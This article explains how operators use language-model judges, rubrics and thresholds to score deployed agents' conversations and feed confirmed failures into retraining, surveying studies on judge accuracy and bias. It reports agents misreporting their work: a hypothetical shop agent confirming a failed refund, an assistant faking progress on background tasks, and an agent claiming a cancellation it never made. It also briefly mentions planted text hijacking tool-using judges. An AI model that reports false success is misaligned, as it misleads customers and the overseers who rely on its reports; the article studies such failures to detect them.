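# Automated evaluators and retraining loops for deployed language-model agents

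## What is an evaluator-driven retraining loop?

Many companies now use language models as agents that follow the company's instructions, work over several steps, call software tools such as an order database, and answer users. An evaluator-driven retraining loop uses an agent's past conversations to improve it. A second language model, the evaluator, scores the conversations, and the company picks out the ones that seem to have gone wrong. Corrected versions of these are used to train the agent's next version, whose conversations are scored in the same way once it is deployed.

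An invented case shows the stages. A customer tells an online shop that a £38 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent looks up the order, finds that the policy is to refund damaged goods under £50 without a return, and calls the refund tool. The payment service times out, so the tool returns an error. The agent then writes that the refund is on its way and should arrive within five days. The customer says thanks, gives the chat five stars and leaves, but the refund is never issued.

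The operator's software keeps a *trace* of this run: every message, every tool call with its result, and the final state, which includes a payment record with no refund in it. The final state matters because the agent's messages may not match it. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

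Next, a *judge* (a language model that scores or criticises another model's output) assesses the trace against a *rubric*, the written criteria for scoring. Suppose the shop's rubric covers accuracy, policy compliance and tone, each scored from 1 to 5. The judge gives the kettle conversation 5 for tone and 4 for policy, but 1 for accuracy because the agent reported a success when the tool had returned an error. Any score below the operator's threshold of 3 produces a *flag*, a verdict that the trace probably contains a failure. The *evaluator* consists of the judge, the rubric, the threshold and whatever material the judge is given.

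A flagged trace counts as a *confirmed failure* only after a person, or another model working independently, opens the payment record and finds no refund there. Many flags can be wrong. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that NVIDIA runs for its 30,000 employees, which first routes each question to one of seven specialist components. A judge marked 140 questions as misrouted, but review confirmed only 32 of them.

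The next step is *attribution*, which means deciding whether the failure came from the model, its instructions, a tool, the surrounding software or the judge. In the kettle example, the payment service caused the timeout, which engineers have to fix, and the model caused the false assurance. In a November 2026 guide to its Foundry platform, Microsoft puts this triage before any change to the agent, and one of the causes to rule out is the evaluator, since a new grading prompt or threshold shifts the scores even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

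For failures that are the model's fault, the operator prepares a *repair*, a corrected version of the decision where the agent went wrong. In the refund case, the agent acted correctly until the error message, so the repair starts there. In the repair, the agent tries the refund once more and, if it fails again, tells the customer and passes the case to a person. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for retraining small deployed models that stores judged traces in much the same form, with the input, the model's output, the corrected output, a pass-or-fail verdict and the judge's reasoning. It also reports that retraining on everything indiscriminately made the model sharply worse once the data became noisy, which is a reason to sort the traces first.

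The operator trains the model on this repair and many others to produce a candidate version. Before the candidate replaces the deployed agent, it must pass a *promotion gate*, a set of tests and approvals. One possible test is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the candidate write a new one, and checks the result for undesired behaviour. In the kettle example, the operator would give the candidate the same tool error and see what it writes. If the candidate passes, it usually goes to a small share of users first. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends this gradual rollout and warns against agents that modify themselves while running, because a bad automatic update reaches every copy at once.

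### Why operators want one

The most obvious reason to automate evaluation is volume. In contact centres with human staff, reviewers typically audit less than 5% of interactions, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* reports more than 11 million calls a day on the company's agent platform. A call may not be a whole conversation, but reviewing 5% of them would still mean more than 550,000 reviews a day.

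Users' ratings do not fill the gap, because they are few and can be wrong. NVIDIA's assistant handled about 2,000 queries a week, but Shukla and colleagues collected only 1,224 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in three months, 495 of them negative. If the volume held steady, that is roughly one rating for every twenty queries. The most harmful errors are high ratings for bad answers, such as the kettle customer's five stars.

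Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures come to light only once a model meets the full range of real use, so testing before release misses them. At OpenAI, Sheahan had judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then determine whether the model had caused it. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one case, the assistant kept promising to do work in the background, which it could not do, and reported progress on it while the user waited for hours.

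Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE*, which describes a full loop at the delivery company Meituan, that a deployed agent also meets situations its own behaviour produced. In the kettle example, the customer comes back a week after the false promise, angry about a refund that does not exist. Logs from an older, more careful agent would contain few such conversations.

People were still involved in this work as of 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed builders of deployed agents between July and October of that year. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used language-model judges; many used both. In the accompanying interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review the cases where the judge's confidence was low, and some teams had them review a random sample of the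 rest.

### Two ways to score, and how to score the scorer

The kettle judge worked *pointwise*, giving each trace its own set of scores. In *pairwise* scoring, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tradeoff. Pointwise scores can miss small differences, and they drift more when the operator changes the judge model. Pairwise verdicts are steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions compared (ten versions of an agent make 45 pairs). Pointwise scoring is usually the choice for live traffic, since each customer gets one answer and there is nothing to compare it with. Pairwise scoring fits the promotion gate, where an old and a new version can both answer the same request.

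Either way, the judge will make mistakes, and the operator needs to know how many and of which kind. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 traces and has experts establish the truth about each, and 50 turn out to contain a real failure. Setting that against the evaluator's flags gives four counts (invented, like the kettle):

| | Real failure | Sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 (caught) | 95 (false alarms) |
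| **Not flagged** | 10 (missed) | 855 (correctly left alone) |

*Recall* (also called sensitivity in medical statistics) is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of traces without a failure that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that are real failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

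Precision is only 30% because failures are rare. There are nineteen sound traces for every bad one, so false alarms outnumber the real failures caught even though the false-alarm rate is low. Precision also falls when retraining improves the agent, unless the evaluator improves too. If only 10 of the 1,000 traces were real failures, the same evaluator would catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms, and precision would be about 7%.

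Of the NVIDIA judge's 140 flags, 32 were real errors, a precision of 23%. Shukla and colleagues report that it detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", which seems inconsistent with their own counts, since 77% is the share of its flags that were false. Those two counts are not enough to calculate its recall. To measure recall, someone has to do the more laborious work of reviewing the traces that the judge did not flag.

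### What changes in the agent

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. For an agent, that text includes its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. A confirmed failure can lead to a change in either the weights or the text.

*Supervised fine-tuning* changes the model's weights so that it imitates example outputs. The model receives the kettle trace up to the tool error as input, and training raises the probability of each word of the repair. The model learns what to write at that point, but gets no direct signal about what was wrong with its original message.

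In *preference optimisation*, each training example pairs a better continuation of a trace with a worse one, here the repair with the false assurance. In the common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training raises the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one, measured against the model as it was before training.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at the same situation, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write the repair. The score can come from a judge, in which case the model learns the judge's mistakes too.

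*Edits to prompts and tools* do not change the model's weights. The shop could add a line to the agent's instructions ("never confirm a refund until the tool reports success") or rewrite the tool so that its error message is harder to misread. The change takes effect with the next conversation.

Many products that their makers call self-improving do only this kind of editing. Salesforce says its loop keeps the model frozen and changes prompts, tool settings, stored knowledge and workflow. Microsoft's optimiser searches over instructions, skills, tool descriptions and the choice of model, then sends the result to an engineer for approval. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a scheduled agent that compares a coding agent's suggestions with people's responses and proposes a small edit to an instruction file, which then goes through ordinary code review. These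 loops may work well, but none of them retrains a model. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 20 interviews, where 14 teams used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, five used supervised fine-tuning and one used models trained by reinforcement learning.

The teams avoided tuning weights for practical reasons. Tuned weights belong to one particular model, so the work has to be repeated when a better model comes out. Prompts can have the same problem, and some of the same teams kept old models running because a newer one broke workflows built around its predecessor. Salesforce, which sells a platform, adds that anyone can inspect, test and undo a change made outside the model. This seems broadly right, because people can read a new line in a prompt, but they can't tell from reading the weights whether an update has shifted behaviour in conversations unlike the training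 examples.

Fine-tuning a model's weights can still improve accuracy beyond what a better prompt achieves. On NVIDIA's routing task, a model with 8 billion weights was right 14% of the time without any tuning, 86% with a tuned prompt and 96% after fine-tuning. The test set had only about 270 questions, but the ten-point gap is probably more than noise. The fine-tuned model matched the accuracy of the model it was meant to replace, which was almost nine times its size, while being cheaper to run and cutting the delay from 0.26 seconds to 0.08.

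### Where the idea came from

Many parts of these loops are older than language models. Trained reviewers in contact centres filled in standard scorecards long before software could do it, and the cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing that NVIDIA's engineers adopted comes from IBM's work on self-managing computer systems in the 2000s. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) describes an early chatbot version. The bot estimated how satisfied its conversation partner was. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the bot saved the partner's next message as a new training example. Otherwise, it asked what it should have said instead. Nobody inspected or cleaned the feedback it gathered.

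That bot lacked a judge that could assess open-ended answers. In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI used AI feedback to train an assistant to be harmless, with a model instead of people comparing pairs of replies. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of model judges as substitutes for human raters, and gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. They compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 expert votes and a large set of crowd votes, and found that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also described several biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Judges are now used for much more than ranking chatbots. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists providing reward signals for reinforcement learning and selecting synthetic training data among their current uses.

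"Data flywheel" is the business name for the whole cycle, in which use produces data, data improves the product, and the better product produces more data. In practice, operators often deliberately keep the cycle from running automatically. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system as a data flywheel, but its live traces never change a rule or a prompt directly. They go into review queues and into sets of old conversations for replay, and the cause of each failure determines what gets changed. For example, missing search results lead to edits in the knowledge base, and mistaken handoffs lead to new examples of when to call in a person.

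## What must an evaluator see and score to judge an agent's output?

An evaluator can catch a failure only if its rubric covers that kind of failure and the judge can see evidence of it. In the kettle case, the rubric included accuracy and the judge could see the payment tool's error. If either had been missing, the chat would have looked like good service.

### Writing the rubric

The operator first chooses which dimensions to score. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Lowe's scores its chatbot on eight: helpfulness, clarity, coherence, conciseness, creativity, instruction adherence, tone and truthfulness. Lowe's scores translated answers on a separate set, which includes cultural appropriateness.

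Dimensions like these describe how an answer reads, but an agent's rubric also needs dimensions for its actions. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses five dimensions, including whether the agent followed the set workflow, how efficiently it resolved the problem and whether it kept to its guardrails. When a rubric lacks dimensions it needs, the judge has nowhere to record those kinds of failure, as happened with one ordering agent.

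Under each dimension the operator writes criteria, which can be graded or pass/fail. A graded criterion such as "Accuracy, 1 to 5" leaves the judge to decide what separates a 2 from a 3, whereas a reviewer can check a pass/fail criterion such as "Every action the agent reports as done has a successful tool result". Under the rubric guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, criteria should be clear, measurable, limited to one aspect and independent of one another. Without independence, one missing refund could lower the agent's scores for accuracy, helpfulness and policy. The guidelines also allow negative criteria, which for the shop might include "the agent revealed another customer's details".

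Graded scores still suit qualities that vary by degree, such as tone, but judges differ in how they use the scale. In the customer-support benchmark, Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than the four other judges on every dimension.

### Combining the scores

The Lowe's pipeline reduces the scores to one number with a weighted average:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each s is the score on one dimension and each w is its weight. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, does the same with pass/fail criteria, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

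An average lets good scores make up for bad ones. Suppose a stranger gives the online shop someone else's order number and asks where the parcel is going. The agent looks up the order, skips the identity check and politely reads out the customer's home address. In another chat, the agent issues a correct refund but is curt and a little long-winded. The judge scores both from 1 to 5, and the shop weights all dimensions equally:

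| | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Tone | Policy | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Address given to a stranger** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| **Correct but curt refund** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 3, both chats pass with the same average score. Giving policy extra weight would bring the first chat's average below 3 only if policy outweighed the other four dimensions combined.

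Taking the minimum score catches the leaked address. This is equivalent to the shop's rule in the kettle example, which flags a trace if any score is below 3. But the minimum also flags the curt refund, and would soon fill a busy shop's review queue with similar cases. With a *veto*, the shop marks a few criteria as hard rules, and breaking any of them fails the trace whatever the other scores are. The shop averages the other criteria, so the leaked address fails and the curt refund passes.

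A veto must act on the final verdict to fail a system outright. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a pre-deployment test for AI systems that support caregivers, judges give each dimension 0 to 3 points, but any "autofail" condition fails the whole system. *OG-Rank* (2025), which trains a model to rank options, applies its veto only to the safety score. A catastrophic safety failure sets that score to −3, the lowest value on a scale from −3 to 3, and the method then adds it to the other scores. With five equally weighted scores, one vetoed and four perfect, the average would still be 1.8, well above the midpoint of 0.

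If a hard rule is vague, the judge will fail sound traces, and because the rule is a veto, high scores on other criteria can't offset the failure. Hard rules should therefore be narrow and, where possible, checkable by ordinary code.

Some rubrics list criteria but not how to combine them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a travel-planning example in which two answers each pass different criteria, and the judge picks a winner even though the result depends on weights missing from the rubric. A judge that reasons better will apply a stated rule more reliably, but it cannot work out a trade-off that the operator left out.

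Operators who use several judges must also combine their verdicts. *DLawBench* (2026), a legal-advice benchmark, takes the median of three. If two judges pass an item and one fails it, the median is a pass, whereas the mean is two-thirds. The choice matters most on dimensions that take professional skill to judge. On two such dimensions, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

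Finally, the shop has to choose a threshold, which it can do by trying different values on its 1,000 expert-checked traces. Suppose that moving the threshold from 3 to 4 catches 45 failures instead of 40, but raises 245 false alarms instead of 95. Catching the five extra failures then takes 155 extra reviews, or 31 each. That is worth doing to find leaked addresses but not curt replies, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each dimension. The shop also has to choose the thresholds again after changing the judge, since a lenient judge such as Gemma-4-31B will pass more traces at the same threshold.

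### Two published pipelines

The Lowe's pipeline, published in July 2026, handles about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Each record holds a user's message, the chatbot's response and metadata. The pipeline discards records with empty fields or broken timestamps, splits the rest into four batches and sends them to a judge, which returns scores, topic labels and a short rationale in a fixed format. A validation step then checks that every score is present and within range.

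In *selective re-evaluation*, the pipeline sends only the records that fail this check back to the judge, with up to three retries, and merges the new results into the rest. This avoids rerunning a whole day's records. It does not correct wrong scores, because a wrong score in the right format passes the check.

Kumar M and colleagues tested the judge against 12,980 records labelled by four annotators. They report an F1 of 0.93 for sorting conversations by intent and product group (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). They give no comparable figure for helpfulness or truthfulness, the scores an operator would use to find failures. Each record had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often the annotators would have agreed. The pipeline also does not yet cover detailed tool traces, so in the kettle case its judge would receive the promise of a refund without the error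 message behind it.

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, published in November 2026, Ren and Ahn have judge models answer only narrow yes-or-no questions about a conversation, such as whether the agent's answer reaches a conclusion or whether the user had to repeat a request. Fixed, versioned rules then compute every score from the judge models' answers, so the same answers always produce the same score. They tried this on logs from 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team runs.

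One rule scores the quality of an answer as S = D × (the share of applicable checklist items that the answer passes), where D records whether the answer was delivered. An answer that never arrived scores zero, however good its text. Another rule labels the user's experience in a session as "blocked" if the user gave up or showed frustration, and "struggled" if the user had to repeat or repair something. A single-turn session with no such sign counts as unknown, because a user who leaves silently may have been dissatisfied.

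Ren and Ahn include a checklist item in the score only if two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, agree on it with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overclaiming fell below the threshold with a kappa of 0.21, as Opus found 53 cases and Sonnet found 15.

The rules made the verdicts more consistent. Kappa was 0.63 when the two models labelled session outcomes directly and 0.81 when rules derived the outcomes from the models' facts. The gain was smaller for answer quality, where the intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the raters or noise) rose from 0.81 to 0.86. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Both models come from the same company and could share mistakes, and Ren and Ahn had no human-labelled set to check them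 against.

Ren and Ahn also found a serious fault in their own evaluator. To save money, the first version showed the judges only the beginning and end of long answers, which for the longest reports was about 6% of the text. When the judges checked for internal contradictions, they passed 18 of 20 reports based on these excerpts, but only one after reading the full text.

A new version of the agent passes only if it shows no significant decline on any component and breaks no hard rule; the design uses no overall average. Ren and Ahn tested this gate on old logs by comparing random halves of the users, where any difference is a false alarm. A simple test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could move a rate. A version that accounted for users and used calibrated thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. It could reliably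 detect a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed deliveries, but repeated requests had to rise by 18 points to be detected as reliably. Neither the gate nor the live triggers were connected to production yet, and no fix had gone through a real release.

### The same judge with and without the source

Missing evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judge the same outputs with and without the material the outputs had to respect, such as a source document. They call a judge *blind* without this material and *informed* with it.

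In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not give enough information to say. A judge that could not see the passages found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

In the cleanest comparison, Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but without the document it scored well below Gemini with it.

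Giving the judge the source helped only slightly on some tasks. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When the judge had to find errors in translations from English, the source made it miss more of them.

A judge may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers to questions, showing the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Recall fell only slightly, from 0.927 to 0.908, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target they had set in advance. This is consistent with the results for Ren and Ahn's clipped reports. Selected sentences can be enough to check one claim against a source, but the judge needs both parts of a report to find a contradiction between them.

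Irrelevant material can be worse than none. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when given the source for a different question, against 12.4 with no source. A reference answer can also mislead the judge. On news summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 when a correct human-written summary was added, probably because good summaries select different facts and the judge marked true sentences as errors when the human's summary did not contain them. On questions with a single right answer, however, a judge did better with the reference answer (0.919) than with the source (0.852). Customer service is probably closer to the summaries, since there are many good ways to answer a refund request.

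In a test that varied whether the judge received the source and whether it received a list of what counts as a defect, the source accounted for the judge's whole gain in recall, while the list mainly removed false alarms. Kumar and colleagues reached this finding after their original prediction about the test had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a point.

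An evaluator can also work without generating text. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. On answers that stay close to their source, it found about as many errors as the informed judge (recall of 0.927 against 0.915) with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it flagged nearly everything and did little better than guessing.

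Missing material also lowers the agent's own accuracy. Two models answered 32% and 45% of a set of questions correctly with no supporting text. With the right text they scored 93% and 95%, and with irrelevant text they each scored 20%. An operator diagnosing a failure should therefore check what material the agent had before blaming the model.

### Checking the steps and the final state

Much of the evidence for judging an agent is in the actions it took. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk to measure how much a judge misses when it cannot see those actions. A scripted agent handles each case correctly, and a program then inserts a single fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, so every faulty run has a matching correct run.

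Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because their text was identical. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates, which here was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

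The step-checking judge, for its part, usually missed invented promises added to otherwise correct replies. It caught one such sentence, about a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 tries. In one run the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. The judge confirmed that each of the six steps was correct and passed the run. The claim resembles the kettle agent's false assurance, so a rubric should include a separate check of whether the trace supports each claim in the reply.

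Real faults are also less clear-cut than inserted ones. When a language model ran the refund desk for 60 cases, a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of them. Both studies were small and tested one model with 14 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might do much better. But the reply-only judge's zero should hold for any model, because no judge can tell apart two identical inputs.

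Some evidence is not in the trace. For example, a script the agent wrote may fail when run, and a judge with tools can run it to find out. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) finds that running code and searching are the most common tools. Some systems call these tools according to fixed rules, while others call them only when the evidence so far is weak, or choose each check based on the previous result.

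In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge evaluate 516 agent runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. For the files, databases and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 (out of 100) and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 without them (61.0), but not Gemini 3 Pro (75.1). The gain depended on the task; GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on databases. Allowing more rounds of checking helped, but increasing reasoning effort did not reliably help.

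These checks take time and infrastructure. Shi and colleagues ran a separate cloud machine for every office task they replayed. A judge with tools can also misread their results, and text planted in a web page or file can hijack it, according to You and colleagues. An operator also has to limit the judge to read-only access or a copy of the system. If the kettle judge re-ran the refund call on the live system to see whether it worked, it might pay the customer.

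You et al. found that judges that use tools had no consistent advantage on standard benchmarks, where the task is usually to pick the better of two fixed answers. This is not very surprising, because a judge has little to look up in those tests. The result suggests reserving tools for verdicts that depend on outside facts.

Running the same judge more times is a poor substitute for giving it more evidence. Taking the majority of three runs tripled Mohammadi's judging time, from 10 to 30 seconds per trace, with no measurable gain, mostly because all three runs missed the same faults. Eight hand-written rules in plain code took far less compute. They caught every fault of four kinds and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, but they missed all the invented promises.

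### Acting on a blind judge's reports

A blind judge can do more harm when a system acts on what it reports. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers using a judge's complaints, then scored the revisions automatically, without using a judge. For comparison, some models got only an instruction to revise, and others got a true list of defects (on the question-answering and arithmetic tasks, just the fact that the answer was wrong). The main test used 1,080 responses to prompts with checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. These are the results after one round:

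| | Instruction following (constraints passed) | Question answering (correct) | Arithmetic (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before revision** | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| **Blind judge's report** | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| **Informed judge's report** | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| **Told only to revise** | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| **True defect report** | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, models did worse with the blind judge's reports than with no report. With the reports, they fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as already broken, and the models broke the rest while trying to fix something else. Over repeated rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the pass rate fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

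The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. On question answering, the blind judge caused a small loss, no different from the loss caused by a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the blind judge's loss was within noise. The bare instruction lowered the arithmetic score most, perhaps because a model with nothing new to check changes correct answers. On instruction following, the informed judge's lead over the bare instruction was one point, too small to count as a win. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, informed reports raised scores on all three tasks, and blind reports still lowered them.

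The blind judge in the instruction-following test saw neither the user's request nor the constraints, which could be considered unrealistic. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which the judge saw the request but not the constraints, as if the constraints were in the operator's instructions. The pass rate still fell by 8 points. A deployed judge that reads the conversation but not the company's policy is in much the same position.

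The judge's feedback matters as well as the information it receives. A low score alone does not identify what the model should fix. On the same subset, giving the model only a score from 1 to 5 raised the pass rate by 3.6 points, while telling it to revise without a score raised it by 5.9 points.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the harm to the reports' low precision, because false complaints make a model break things that were right. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after their first prediction about the loop had failed. Most of their quantitative predictions failed too. Of the 81 predictions they wrote down beforehand and tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The comparisons between blind and informed judges held up much better than the theory behind them.

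The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so a wrong report spoiled only one answer. In a retraining loop, the same report could become a training example and affect many later conversations, even before the model starts to learn what the judge rewards.

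## Which systematic errors do language-model judges make?

A judge with a good rubric and all the evidence can still make mistakes, and some of them are biases, which push its verdicts in the same direction every time. Averaging several runs reduces random errors but not biases, because a bias recurs in every run.

To measure a bias, researchers give judges cases where they know the right verdict in advance. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of answers that were equally good but differed in one respect, such as length, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is:

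b = (share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature) − (share where it picks the other answer)

A judge's length bias is the share of pairs in which it picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and calls the rest ties has a length bias of 0.4. Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B.

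These tests compared pairs of answers, whereas a production evaluator usually scores one trace at a time. Some biases arise only when a judge compares answers, and those matter much less for flagging.

### Order

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, usually first. When Soumik showed judges the same answer twice, none had a position bias above 0.04. This is an easy test, though, because a judge can detect that the two texts are identical.

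When the answers differ, order still changes many verdicts. Soumik also ran 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. With a plain prompt, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results were ties. With a more demanding prompt, only 12.5% were, because fewer verdicts changed with the order. On a harder task, choosing between research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that swapping the order moved models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. A judge can change its verdict often without favouring either position overall, so a position bias near zero doesn't rule out order effects.

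This affects a promotion gate that compares the old agent's answers with the new one's, so the operator should run each comparison twice, once with each agent's answer first. It doesn't affect a judge that scores a single trace.

### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Soumik paired 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. Llama (0.44), Gemini Pro (0.40) and Gemini Flash (0.24) leaned towards the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12). All five could recognise missing content, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time when it was paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

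Formatting had a larger effect. When the judges compared the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose, Gemini Pro had a bias of 0.76 towards markdown, Gemini Flash 0.72, Claude 0.68 and Llama 0.40. GPT-4o was again the exception at 0.10. To test whether markdown is just easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between their choices and those of most judges is wide.

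Both biases could plausibly raise the score of an answer judged alone, although Soumik did not test this. If all of an agent's answers look alike, the increase is roughly constant, and a threshold chosen on expert-checked traces already accounts for it. But if the format changes, for example because a new version of the agent starts using bullet points, the agent could get higher scores and fewer flags while failing just as often. An operator can check for this by reformatting some old traces without changing their content and scoring them again.

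### Leniency

A lenient judge scores work higher than experts would. In production, this can raise a failure's score above the flagging threshold, so the failure goes unflagged.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured it on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with one AI as counsellor and another as client. Fifteen counselling experts and four judges rated the complete transcripts from 1 to 5. All four judges rated overall quality too high:

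| Judge | Average overall score | Gap from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 4.1 | +1.17 |
| **Fable 5** | 4.3 | +1.37 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 4.5 | +1.53 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 4.9 | +1.93 |

Based on these figures, the experts' average is about 2.95. The online shop's rule flags any score below 3, so it would flag the experts' average but none of the four judges' averages, which are all well above 3.

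The gap also varied by dimension. Claude Opus 4.8's scores were within 0.1 of the experts' on partnership with the client and on drawing out the client's own reasons to change, but 0.93 too high on responding to the client's reasons *not* to change. An operator therefore can't correct a judge by subtracting the same amount from every score.

One possible cause, suggested by Kiuchi and colleagues, is that judges reward fluent, supportive wording and overlook what the counsellor missed. Their study can't confirm this because it didn't include clumsier versions of the same sessions. The sessions also came from 2024 models, and the experts had no joint training on the scale, so their average rating is a reasonable but imperfect standard.

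If a judge scores work higher than experts do by a steady amount, raising the threshold can offset the gap, provided the judge still gives worse work lower scores. A judge that averages 4.9 out of 5 leaves little room for this correction. Some judges gave nearly identical scores across three runs, but this consistency did not reliably bring their scores closer to the experts'.

### Preference for its own text

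*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own model's output higher than it deserves. A judge giving its own work higher scores than other models' work is not enough to show self-preference, because its own work may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own work an average of 4.88 out of 7 and other models' work 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's work among the best.

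When several judges score the same work, their scores can't differ because of its quality, but they can differ because some judges are more lenient. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) report in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own image captions an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. Gemini might favour its own captions, or it might score all captions leniently.

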